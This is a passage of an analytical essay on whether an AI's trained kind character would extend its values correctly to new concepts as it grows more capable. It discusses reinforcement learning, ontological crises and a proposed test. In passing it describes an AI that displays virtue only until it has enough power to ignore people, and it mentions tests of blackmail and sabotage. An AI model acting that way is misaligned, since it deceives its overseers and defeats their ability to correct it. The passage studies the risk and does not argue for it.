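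The post then discusses how a character affects a system that reasons before it acts. Suppose a robot wants to make coffee and a baby is sitting in the way. A kind character won't think of kicking the baby aside, and if the idea did come up, it would reject the plan because of what would happen to the baby. Reinforcement learning strengthens the parts of the network that led to successful answers, so the system gets better at both proposing plans and choosing between them. If this continues until the system is superintelligent, its world model will need parts that were not in the world model of anyone whose writing it learned from. The post illustrates the problem with the question of what a virtuous Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge, as opposed to warthing it".

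Nobody knows how human values apply to the system's new concepts, and the training data doesn't specify it. The system must still extend its values to those concepts, and how it does so will depend on its training. People who became more intelligent in a way they approved of would have time to adjust their goals as they learned. The system would instead have worked through an enormous number of math and programming problems for reward. The post argues there is no reason to expect two such different processes to produce the same values. In the comments, the author compares this to two people firing a paintball and an arrow at a wall in the dark, where the arrow will probably miss the paint.

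A footnote adds that the theorem about natural latents doesn't help, because a superintelligence would predict the world differently from us. This objection is correct for the theorem's full guarantee. The weaker guarantee for redundant concepts might still cover "alive", but probably not "dignified".

The comparison with shots in the dark is the weakest part of the argument. Developers aim their training at human values, look at the results and correct them. The comparison applies only when they can no longer tell a good result from a bad one. The post does show that a kind character doesn't include instructions for every concept the system might encounter, but not how wrong the system's own extension of its values would be.

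### Would people do any better?

One commenter on the post replies that people who set out to improve themselves would also have no benevolent superintelligence to imitate, and that their success would depend on the method. The commenter thinks selecting embryos for intelligence seems fairly safe but has an upper limit, while direct changes to the brain have no such limit but might distort people's values much as reinforcement learning would.

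This undermines the post's standard, though it doesn't make the AI any safer and the commenter doesn't claim that it does. "What people would want on reflection" has no single answer if different ways of becoming wiser lead to different values. Demski's ghost believers, who wanted to become wiser before choosing new values, faced the same difficulty.

A second reply is that a model never has to start guessing what a superintelligence would do. Developers alternate between training a model's character and training its abilities, and this commenter expects the motivations they keep strengthening to last. The danger would be a character whose values had been bad all along, and that displayed virtue only until it had enough power not to care what people thought.

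That is a plausible account of how motivations persist, but the invented words raise a different difficulty. A character could remain sincerely kind and still apply its kindness badly to something new. Gradual growth helps if people can correct each small mistake. Suppose that each of a hundred rounds of training changes how a value applies in 1% of cases, chosen at random. If nobody corrects the changes, only about 37% of cases will remain unaffected through all hundred rounds. Developers could prevent this by fixing the errors after every round, but only while they can recognise them.

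Another commenter points out that reinforcement learning selects from answers the existing character could have given. On this view, the trained system is like the old one with unusually good luck, and the amount of selection limits how far it can move towards danger. Choosing the best of eight answers, for example, is three bits of selection. The limit is real but not very reassuring, because a thousand such choices could add up to 3,000 bits, and a long training run involves far more than a thousand.

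Developers may not need a superintelligent character. Human writing contains plenty of careful and honest researchers, so developers could train AI systems to do alignment research at about human level and leave the harder problem to those systems. This avoids the gap in the training data for the first generation. The AI researchers would still face the gap when they designed their successors, though there could be a great many of them and they might work cheaply.

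### Compared with an ontological crisis

The post's scenario resembles the crisis that de Blanc described, but most of the parts are different:

| | De Blanc's agent | A character that outgrows human concepts |
|---|---|---|
| What the values refer to | States of the old world model | What a certain human-like character would want |
| What changes | A new model replaces the old one | Training gradually adds concepts, and most old ones may remain |
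| What happens to the values | They are undefined until the agent finds a map | The network always gives some answer |
| What determines the new values | A map based on the structure of the two models | Whatever ways of generalising the network has learned |
| How people could notice a problem | The agent can't compare its actions | They would have to know what the character ought to want |

The second column describes a less abrupt change. A model that learns about greenge keeps its concept of a baby, so its kindness to babies could survive, much as a shard theorist would expect. It can also reason in words about what the new concept means for people, which de Blanc's agent could not do. If plorking turned out to poison children through several intermediate steps, a kind character that understood those steps would have good reason to oppose it.

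The problem is harder when the steps don't lead back to anything people have a view about. De Blanc could measure how well his map preserved the agent's predictions, but there is nothing comparable to measure here because the kind, superintelligent character doesn't exist. One commenter on the post notes that the closest thing to a true version of it is the developers' incomplete mental image. A system clever enough to notice this might conclude that it is not the character it has been playing. Its idea of itself would then fail to carry over, which would be close to an ontological crisis in the older sense.

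The tests in *Teaching Claude Why* don't address this difficulty, because blackmail and sabotage are familiar concepts even when the situation is new. A direct test would have to introduce a new concept. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests how to do this. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", without any examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German. Researchers could similarly train a model on documents about an imaginary process that harms people. The documents would never describe the process as harmful, so the model could recognize the harm only by combining several facts. Researchers could then give the model a task in which that process was the easiest way to succeed.

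Such a test would show whether a character's values extend to a concept that the model has only just learned. The researchers could grade the answers because they had invented the process and knew what it did. If no human could understand the concept, they would have no known correct answers to compare against.
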